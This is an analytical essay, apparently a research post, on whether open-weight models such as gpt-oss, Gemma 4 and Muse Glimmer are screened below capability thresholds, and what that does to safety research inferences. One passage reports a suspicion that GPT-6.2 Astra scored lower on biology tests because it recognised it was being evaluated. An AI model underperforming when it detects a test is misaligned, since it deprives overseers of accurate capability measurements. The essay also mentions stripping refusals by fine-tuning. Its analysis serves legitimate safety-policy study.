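There is usually other evidence besides the test, and it can matter as much. Suppose a model tests half a standard error below the line, but earlier evidence, as uncertain as the test, put it one standard error above. Averaging the two puts the model a quarter of a standard error above the line, with a 64% chance that it is truly above. If the earlier evidence had put it one standard error below the line, the same test result would leave a 14% chance that it is truly above.

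On TroubleshootingBench, which is built from unpublished laboratory procedures, the retrained gpt-oss model scored 25.7%, according to the unofficial Papernotes summary, against a bar of 36.4%. With 52 questions, the standard error is about 6 points, so the model was about 1.8 standard errors below the bar, and the formula gives a chance of about 4%. On ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, its unofficial score of 28.2% is more than three standard errors below the median expert's 42%. These calculations are rough because the bars are also uncertain. OpenAI based the bars on 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench and 19 for ProtocolQA.

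So random error probably explains little of Greenblatt's 25%. The bigger doubt is whether those bars are in the right place. The High threshold concerns help for a novice, while the tests compare the model with people who hold doctorates in biology. A model could be worse than those experts at finding the mistake in a procedure and still greatly help a beginner who has no expert to ask. The tests could also overstate the danger, because a model can do well on written questions and be of little use to someone who can't handle cells and viruses without contaminating them. Only a study of novices doing laboratory work would measure this directly. Without one, a 25% chance of error seems reasonable, though nobody could derive it from the scores.

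Premise 2 is therefore uncertain for gpt-oss in biology. It is more likely to hold in cybersecurity, where the model could not get through an easy practice network without hints. But if the premise is wrong about biology, that does little to weaken the objection. If gpt-oss was above the High threshold, it was probably only just above, since it did no better than o3 on most of the tests. Researchers would then have a model slightly above the threshold in one category, but still nothing comparable to a flagship at Critical in cybersecurity.

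### Retraining before release and improvements afterwards

OpenAI judges an open model by its maliciously fine-tuned version, which is stricter than testing the model as published. Suppose, hypothetically, that the threshold is a score of 50, and that a model scores 40 as published and 52 after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI would not release it, even though the version most researchers would use scores well below the threshold. An open model therefore has to score below the threshold as published, by at least about as much as malicious fine-tuning can add.

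That margin was probably small for gpt-oss. Retraining made no clear difference in cybersecurity. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser, both of which a researcher could do without a large budget. They had not expected a dramatic change in general ability, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. An attacker might be able to add much more to a model published with less of this training, and its developer would then have to leave a wider margin.

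A developer can also leave a margin for doubt. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. If a developer relied only on the test and wanted less than a 5% chance of publishing a model above the threshold, it would have to reject every model that measured within about 1.6 standard errors of the threshold. That would make premise 2 more likely to be true, but outsiders would lose access to some models that were below the threshold.

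After release, however, the weights stay the same while other people's tools and methods improve, which is one reason OpenAI treats its measurements as a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues suggest that, besides better scaffolding and the filtered biology documents, people could use specialised security software, combine gpt-oss with other models, or have a second model choose the best of many attempts.

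An organisation with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker could achieve larger gains. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result, which others then build on. METR notes that this was outside the threat model OpenAI asked it to consider. It seems one of the more plausible ways for gpt-oss to exceed the High threshold, since the start-up would pay for the expensive retraining and need not intend any harm.

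OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations when needed. But if a reassessment changed its conclusion about gpt-oss, OpenAI could only announce the change. The original conclusion is therefore best read as a judgement about what people could do with the model in August 2025, with some allowance for improvement.

A gain of this kind would make gpt-oss a better proxy, at least in absolute terms. It might not bring the model closer to the flagship, because better tools and scaffolding usually help closed models too. Measuring the gain would require repeating OpenAI's biology and cyber tests with newer methods. A higher score on a general benchmark would not show whether the model had crossed the High threshold.

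### When OpenAI could relax its requirements

Premise 1 also depends on OpenAI keeping to its policy. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system at High or Critical without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
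- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The provision changes the safeguards a High model needs but not the definition of High. For open weights, the last condition is the hardest to meet. If the rival had offered its model only through an interface, even with weak safeguards, OpenAI could hardly claim that publishing the weights of an equally capable model was more protective. So the provision would probably let OpenAI release a High open model only after the rival had published the weights of its own. Even then, OpenAI would need some advantage that survived retraining, such as better filtering of the training data.

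The gradual advance through small releases that Wallace and colleagues warned about could have a similar effect. Suppose open models are 20 points below the line on some test, and developers accept any release that improves on the best existing open model by no more than 4 points. Five releases could close the gap. OpenAI's absolute threshold should stop it from taking the last step itself, but if a competitor without such a threshold took it, OpenAI could then consider whether the provision applied. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' deployments when it decides whether the safeguards for a High model are sufficient.

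How much safety is "sufficient" is a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of version 2, argues that the policy isn't much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident OpenAI must be that they work. The critique also raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. The vagueness about safeguards matters for open weights because researchers are trying to build models that resist harmful retraining. If OpenAI accepted such a method as an adequate safeguard, it could publish a model above High without changing the threshold or waiting for a rival.

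OpenAI can also change the framework, and is already revising it. Its leaders make the final decision on a release after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. Premise 1 therefore describes OpenAI's current policy well, but the framework does not require the company to keep High as the limit for its next open model.

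## Do Google, Meta and others screen their open models in the same way?

If OpenAI were the only developer that screened its open models, researchers could study another developer's open models instead. Google and Meta also keep their flagship models closed, publish the weights of related models, and have written policies on dangerous capabilities. But their policies cover partly different dangers, and Meta has published a model that might not have passed OpenAI's test.

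### Google's Gemma 4

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, and Gemini is its closed line. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists five sizes for the current generation, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a range of 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. On its *Gemma 4* product page, Google DeepMind offers the two smallest for phones and tiny computers such as the Raspberry Pi, and says it optimised the three largest for consumer graphics processors.

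The *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, is Google's policy on dangerous capabilities. It relies mainly on Critical Capability Levels, which Google defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. These levels resemble OpenAI's High threshold, and if Google applied them strictly to Gemma, they would act as a release threshold for the same reason that High does.

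Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers a closed model, lists four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. Google also has an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI no longer has a threshold for persuasion, so a strict screen for manipulation at Google could hold back a model that OpenAI would publish. People who study how highly persuasive models influence their users would then have one fewer model to test.

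None of this shows whether Google tested Gemma 4 against these levels, or whether it retrained the model to be harmful before testing it. A policy for flagship models is weak evidence of what a company does with a model small enough to run on a laptop. Meta's tests of its own open model provide some outside evidence about Gemma's biological knowledge, because they used the 31-billion-parameter version as a comparison.

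### Meta's Muse Glimmer

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept Muse Spark closed at its launch in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model of about 30 billion parameters. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which means it trained Glimmer to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Unsloth, a company that adapts open models for local use, has reposted Meta's model card under the title *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

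The policy behind the card, version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. In each domain, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome, works out the scenarios that could lead to it, and assesses whether a model would contribute substantially to any of them. It then rates the model critical, high, or "moderate or lower", usually by testing a version without safety mitigations. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, and either can approve deployment after considering the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate".

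Glimmer did not have to go through this process. The policy applies to what Meta calls Frontier AI, and Meta considers Glimmer outside that category because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's Preparedness Team rated it anyway, at moderate or lower in all three domains.

Only the chemical and biological rating comes from tests of Glimmer. Meta inferred the cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model with the same ratings. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it tested gpt-oss-120b and assumed that the smaller gpt-oss-20b was safe too. The inference is less reliable for Glimmer because anyone can retrain it to be better at hacking, whereas only Meta can retrain Muse Spark. A model that is weaker overall might then match a stronger one in a narrow skill. Meta's card includes no test of a version retrained for harm. OpenAI found that intensive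 training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, which is mildly reassuring, but gpt-oss is a different model.

For biology and chemistry, Meta published these scores, with Moonshot AI's much larger open-weight model Kimi K3 as a reference:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
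| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| WMDP (hazardous chemistry) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (faulty laboratory procedures) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and "strictly" less capable than larger open models, and so is unlikely to make new threats possible. "Strictly" is too strong for ProtocolQA. If Meta used the usual 108 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is almost 4 points, and Kimi K3 leads by only 1.7. The gap in virology is a more convincing 11 points. (OpenAI used its own corrected version of ProtocolQA, so these scores can't be compared with the much lower ones for gpt-oss.)

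This is an argument about marginal risk, and it would allow stronger small models as larger open models improve. Meta also tested Glimmer on the obstacles that tend to stop real attackers, and again rated it moderate or lower. That test is closer to what OpenAI did, because its result doesn't depend on what competitors have published.

Gemma 4 scored higher than Glimmer on four of the six tests but lower than Kimi K3 on all six. So it probably added little to the biological knowledge available from open models, whatever screening Google did.

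### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's own services.

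Meta had already found the closed models in this line potentially dangerous without safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* explains that the company could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk for the original Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable inside the Meta AI assistant. By July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) put the next version at the high threshold before mitigations for chemical and biological risk and also for cybersecurity, while loss of control stayed at moderate or lower. Meta released that version too, because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every domain.

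If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, Meta has published the weights of a model that, without safeguards, it could not confidently place below its own high threshold. When in similar doubt, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as if it had crossed the threshold. Extra safety training may not resolve the concern, since OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with one additional round of training.

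Meta may have had good reasons. It might have found 1.2 less dangerous than 1.1, or its new safety training harder to remove than usual. It might also have thought that people could already get as much from other open models. In Meta's own results, Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark Open 85 to 76.4 on a coding test, as Arab 48 reports, although Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools. Meta has said that the model passed release criteria derived from its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Judging by its name, the framework is a newer policy than the one Meta used for Glimmer.

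Meta has changed how it treats high-risk models. Under its first framework, it would not release such a model in its current state, as TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* explained. Version 2 allows Meta to deploy a model that would contribute substantially to a threat scenario, once Meta has defined, implemented and validated safeguards. Meta's *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* applies the framework's standards to open, closed and API releases alike, and a move from closed to open release is one of the changes that call for an updated risk report. A model with a high rating therefore needs safeguards before release. Whether the rating also blocks publication of the weights depends on which safeguards Meta will accept for weights that anyone can retrain.

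This weakens premise 1 of the objection, that developers publish an open sibling only if they judge it to be below the release threshold. The premise describes OpenAI's practice well, but Meta may have published a model, Muse Spark Open, whose underlying capabilities reach Meta's version of High. The two companies define the level differently, so the model would not necessarily count as High at OpenAI. Meta also still keeps stronger models closed. It offers its Muse Wonder models through its API but does not publish their weights.

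### The three developers compared

| | OpenAI: gpt-oss | Google: Gemma 4 | Meta: Muse Glimmer | Meta: Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written release threshold | High, in practice | Critical Capability Levels; use for Gemma unconfirmed | Model outside the policy's scope; Meta rated it anyway | Release criteria from an apparently newer policy |
| Domains | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | For Gemini 3 Pro: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, manipulation | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, loss of control | For Muse Spark 1.1: the same as for Glimmer |
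| Method | Tests of the published model and of versions retrained for harm | Unconfirmed | Biology and chemistry tests; inference from Muse Spark 1.0 elsewhere | Unconfirmed; Meta tested 1.1 without mitigations |
| Published numbers | Test scores, but not the scores that would count as High | Meta's biology and chemistry scores for the 31B model | Six biology and chemistry scores | Coding and tool-use scores; risk scores unconfirmed |
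| Review | Internal Safety Advisory Group; METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang commented on the method | Unconfirmed | Meta's Preparedness Team | Unconfirmed; version 2 gives the decision to two Meta executives |
| Effect on the release | Delay for testing | None known | Probably none | Possibly a delay |

xAI has published the weights of some flagship models after replacing them with newer ones. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed while publishing others. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek published open models of similar capability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations.

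### What kept the open models weaker

A model can pass a safety test without the test having had any effect on it. The developer may have wanted a small model, or one that wouldn't compete with its paid products. Roughly, the capability of an open sibling is

$$c=\min(S, K, T)$$

where S is the best the developer can do at the size it has chosen, K is the most capability it is commercially willing to give away, and T is the release threshold. The threshold makes a difference only when T is the smallest of the three. Otherwise the open model would be just as weak without it.

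The limit on Glimmer was almost certainly size. Meta compressed its language model to under 20 gigabytes so that it would run on consumer machines with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, which reduced accuracy by about 1% or less. The full Muse Spark could not have fit in that space, and Meta's policy did not apply to Glimmer. Size was probably the limit on Gemma 4 too, because Google aimed it at phones and consumer graphics processors.

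The threshold came closer to holding back gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for additional safety testing, so the screening delayed outsiders' access to the weights but didn't prevent it. The wish to fit the larger model on a single processor probably limited that model too. But gpt-oss stayed below the indicative thresholds for biology mainly because it was weak at one skill, debugging experiments, so a somewhat larger or better-trained model might have failed the screening.

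Hardware explains much less of why Muse Spark Open is weaker than Muse Wonder, since Meta's suggested home set-up for it is a pair of Mac Studio computers with up to a terabyte of memory between them. The gap must have another cause. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for both security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

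Meta reportedly had the same mixture of motives before the first Muse model came out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that before publishing open versions, Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. Either motive could explain the six months between the releases of the closed Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open.

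The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggests that Meta also had a financial reason for the closed launch, because its enormous spending on infrastructure and staff has to start paying for itself. That is the outlet's interpretation, but it fits the history. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) points out that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers while Meta's rivals earned more by selling access. A company that wants both influence and revenue has reason to publish a good model and sell a better one, even if it has no safety concerns.

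So a safety threshold is not yet the main reason that open siblings are weak. That could change, because S and K tend to rise while T mostly stays the same. On Meta's card, Gemma 4 31B scores 85.7% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and Glimmer scores 83.5%. A year before Glimmer, OpenAI reported 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b, which has about four times as many total parameters. The companies may have run the test differently, but models small enough for a good home computer have clearly improved quickly. A later Gemma of the same size could reach a threshold that made no difference to Gemma 4 31B.

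### A proposal without a single cut-off

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, have published a different approach. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the danger of publishing a model depends on more than its capabilities. They would have a developer judge four things together:

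- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will run the model;
- the threat sources, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to the developer's;
- the enabling capability, meaning the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by retraining them;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society could withstand and recover from the harm.

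The environment, the threat sources and the capability determine how much risk a release creates. The model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on society's resilience. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, for instance if more DNA suppliers start screening their orders. OpenAI's High definition for biology doesn't change in this way, because its baseline is fixed at 2021.

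The result places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if maliciously retrained versions would also be acceptable. For a yellow-zone model, it opens access in stages or only to some people, such as vetted researchers and outside auditors. It suspends the release of a red-zone model.

Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions because of concerns about dual use. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is better evidence of safety screening delaying a release than anything from Google or Meta, although the account comes from Z.AI itself.

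Adopting the framework would restrict some outside research and make other research possible. Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, which would keep the weights of some models from the general public. But the yellow zone would let selected researchers study models that a strict cut-off would keep entirely private, and developers might later release the weights publicly if safeguards or society's defences improved enough.

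The proposal is also vague where METR found OpenAI vague. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions but give no formula or scores for combining them, so two developers could put the same model in different zones without either breaking the rules. Outsiders would struggle to show that a developer had chosen a zone for commercial reasons.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does. But they take their red lines from a companion framework that includes one for loss of control, and a model that crosses a red line is not supposed to be published. A developer that followed them could therefore withhold a model for being too good at evading human control, which is the kind of model alignment researchers would most like to have.

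## How far above the threshold are closed flagship models now?

The premise that flagships are above the release threshold was barely true when OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI was then treating one closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and rated none of its models High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. By November 2026, its newest flagship was at High in biology and self-improvement and at Critical in cybersecurity.

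### OpenAI's ratings since April 2025

| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High in all three categories |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Below High in all three categories; weights published |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | First model treated as High in cybersecurity |
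| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | All treated as High in biology and cybersecurity |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | First model at Critical in cybersecurity |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | The same, and High in self-improvement |

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and rated GPT-5 High in biology as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to a copy of the GPT-5 system card kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to published documents. Six months later, a coding model became the first that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating.

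The GPT-5.6 family extended both ratings to cheaper models. Sol was the flagship, Terra a lower-cost option, and Luna the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves, which kept them below Critical.

Less than two months later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had passed that limit. On 5 November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted security customers, as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives some of the company's results. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities,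 588 of them previously unknown.

The two GPT-6.2 models followed twelve days later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports their ratings from the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model rated High in self-improvement that OpenAI has deployed outside the company. The tests for that category included diagnosing failed OpenAI experiments, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and reducing the training time of a small language model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi thinks these tests give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

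### Models treated as High and models shown to be High

OpenAI treats a model as High when it can't rule that level out, so some of the early models in the table may have been below High.

The true distance in August 2025 may therefore have been zero, either because ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were both below the High threshold in biology or because gpt-oss was above it. Greenblatt gave the second possibility a 25% chance. If OpenAI's ratings were all correct, the distance was one level in one category.

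The evidence for the later ratings is stronger. OpenAI moved Astra from possibly Critical to Critical only after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. The system card quoted by thezvi says OpenAI "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Such wording is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence, though. In July OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and a month later it described the same model as "assessed" at High.

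A rating could also be too low. Outside evaluators disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found both improvements and regressions. Scores fell slightly on OpenAI's own tests for the High level. thezvi suspects that the model did worse because it recognised that it was being tested. This is far from established, since different tests often disagree for ordinary reasons. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, which makes the suspicion more plausible. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

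By OpenAI's current ratings, gpt-oss is two levels below the flagship in cybersecurity and one level below it in every other category.

### The cheapest closed models are above the threshold too

OpenAI treats even Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, as High in two categories. Outside researchers are therefore unlikely to get an open version of one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

Free ChatGPT users have been using models at this level since August 2026. That month, OpenAI gave its free and low-cost plans a new default model, and it treated the August versions of both Sol and Luna as High in biology and cybersecurity. It began rolling out GPT-6 across ChatGPT on 7 October, and the new generation is probably at least as capable in both categories.

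So if OpenAI keeps High as its release threshold, a new open sibling would have to be weaker in biology and cybersecurity than every tier of GPT-5.6. It could still match some of those models at other tasks, such as translation or summarising documents, as long as those skills didn't bring it to High. The self-improvement threshold would restrict it much less, because GPT-6.2 Astra is the only model OpenAI has deployed externally at High in that category. An open sibling could be as good at AI research as GPT-6.2 Sol and still pass that part of the screening.

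Critical capability seems to be reaching cheaper models as well. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra through the API. Infobae reports the results of an OpenAI test in which models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier.

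### Measuring the distance

Levels are a coarse way to measure distance. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same cybersecurity rating despite that 22-point difference, and further progress won't change the rating because the framework has no level above Critical.

The best measure would be the same version of a test, run on both gpt-oss-120b and a current flagship. But OpenAI's comparisons tend to leave gpt-oss out. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, it is missing from both the table of health scores, which begins with GPT-5, and the table on prompt injection (attacks hidden in the material a model reads), which begins with GPT-5.1. Scores from the gpt-oss model card can't be compared directly with recent ones, because OpenAI changes its tests and how it grades them. But we can sometimes estimate how gpt-oss would score on a newer test.

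The clearest example is Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. It represents a company network with strengthened security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports these results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
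| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

gpt-oss-120b would almost certainly score zero. Even after OpenAI had retrained it for hacking, it could not get through an easy practice network without hints, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI treats as High, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The gap between gpt-oss and the flagship would then be the full range of the test. A score of zero doesn't show how close a model came, however, so Zero Energy can't tell gpt-oss apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, although there are eleven months of progress between them.

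The set-up also gave both Astra models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. If GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have the same advantage, the contrast between it and the newer models is somewhat exaggerated. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

Zero Energy also doesn't show that the Astra models can break into every target. Infobae reports that in the tests for GPT-6.2, no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

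In medicine, the size of the gap depends heavily on which test one uses. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health conversations, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on it in 2025. HealthBench Professional covers the ways clinicians use these models. OpenAI reports the following scores, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
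| HealthBench | 57.7 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 60.5 |

Closed models made no progress on HealthBench, the older test, between August 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI thinks this test is approaching a noise ceiling, where differences between good models mostly reflect chance and disagreements in grading. HealthBench scores alone may therefore hide how far gpt-oss has fallen behind. On HealthBench Professional, Sol scored 14.3 points higher than GPT-5, and even Luna scored 9.5 points higher. If gpt-oss-120b is no better than GPT-5 at this work, which seems likely, it is at least 14 points behind Sol.

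None of these health scores counts towards High, so the threshold wouldn't directly stop OpenAI from closing that gap with a better open model. The cybersecurity gap is different because a model that could reliably complete Zero Energy would probably be well above High.

### Whether gpt-oss has a successor

OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose open-weight model since July 2026. As of 10 November, its release page listed nine announcements from 9 July to 4 November, including several GPT-6 models and an image generator, but none for an open-weight model. The list omits GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI would be unlikely to leave out a successor to gpt-oss. The GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, are also closed. This check doesn't rule out an open-weight release between August 2025 and early July 2026.

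If there was none in those months either, outside researchers who want an open counterpart to OpenAI's current flagship still have to use a model from August 2025. We would expect a long gap between releases if the threshold were blocking them, but commercial reasons could explain it just as well.

### How much of the distance the threshold accounts for

Part of the gap between gpt-oss and the flagship exists because gpt-oss is older. OpenAI could reduce that part by releasing a newer open model just below the High threshold. The threshold accounts for the rest, the distance from High to the flagship.

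In cybersecurity, gpt-oss failed easy exercises, so a successor could probably improve a great deal before it reached High. Even then, it would probably be far behind a model at Critical. In biology there is less room for improvement, because the retrained gpt-oss stayed below the indicative thresholds mainly due to weakness at one skill, debugging experiments.

An open model has to be below High in all three categories, and the biology threshold would probably be the first to block the release of a successor to gpt-oss. If better general reasoning also makes a model better at troubleshooting experiments, OpenAI couldn't improve its coding or its ability to do AI research without risking a High rating in biology. Filtering the training data might separate these skills, but OpenAI would probably have to filter more aggressively than it did for gpt-oss.

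Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Luna is some evidence that they were right. It is the fastest and cheapest model in its family, so it is probably also the smallest, and OpenAI was treating it as High in two categories less than a year after they wrote. If a model that runs on a single processor can reach High, developers will no longer be able to keep an open version below the release threshold just by making it small. The threshold could then easily be the main limit on the capabilities of a successor to gpt-oss built with the methods behind GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

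## What does removing models above a threshold do to an inference?

The gap between gpt-oss and OpenAI's flagships matters only if researchers can't draw conclusions about the flagships from gpt-oss, which is premise 5 of the objection. The same problem arises whenever a rule decides which cases people can observe. A university that admits only applicants with high test scores, for instance, never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. How much the rule weakens the inference depends on how it works. A developer might withhold a model because it is too capable or because it misbehaved in testing, or might change the model until it passes.

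### Withholding models that are too capable

Let C be a model's capability, T the release threshold, and Y a safety outcome, such as the share of runs in which the model deceives its user. Suppose developers publish every model with C below T and consider nothing else. Then at any capability level c below T,

$$E[Y\mid C=c,\ \text{published}]=E[Y\mid C=c]$$

Statisticians call removing every model above a threshold T truncation. At any level at or below T, the published models have the same average outcome as all models at that level, because the rule removed none of them. Above T, there are no published models from which to calculate an average.

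Removing models above a capability threshold distorts correlations. Suppose capability and the outcome are both normally distributed across models, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.60. Removing the more capable half reduces the standard deviation of capability to 0.603 and the correlation to about 0.41. The slope of the regression line stays at 0.60, so one extra unit of capability still goes with 0.60 extra units of the outcome.

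The correlation falls because capability now varies less, while everything else that affects the outcome varies as much as before. In the full set, capability accounts for 0.36 of the variance in Y and other causes for 0.64. Below the threshold, capability's share shrinks to 0.36 × 0.603², or 0.13, and the 0.64 is unchanged. If ρ is the correlation among all models and u is the restricted standard deviation of capability divided by the full one, the correlation below the threshold is

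$$r=\frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

This is the range-restriction formula. A group that studied only open models and found a correlation of 0.41 would conclude that capability explains 17% of the variation in the outcome, when across all models it explains 36%. Solving the formula for ρ gives a correction:

$$\rho=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+u^2(1-r^2)}}$$

Published benchmark scores for closed models might give a rough value for u. But the correction also assumes that the line stays straight above T and that the scatter around it stays the same, and neither assumption can be tested with data from below T.

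Predictions also become much less precise, even if the line really is straight. In this example, with 20 models spread over the whole range, the standard error of the predicted average at c = 2 is about 0.4. With only the ten below the threshold, it is about 1.2, which is as large as the prediction.

### A rare behaviour below the threshold

Many safety outcomes are rates, which can't follow a straight line for long because they must stay between 0 and 100%. A common assumption is that the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the behaviour occurs, rise in a straight line instead. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of some unwanted behaviour equal −4 + 1.5c, with T at c = 0.

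| Capability | Log-odds | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| c = −1, an open model | −5.5 | 0.4% |
| c = 0, the threshold | −4 | 1.8% |
| c = 2, a flagship | −1 | 27% |

A group that runs the open model 100 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no instance of the behaviour. That result is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%. A curve that stays flat near zero fits that result as well as the true curve does, but the flat curve predicts almost no misbehaviour from the flagship, which misbehaves in more than a quarter of its runs.

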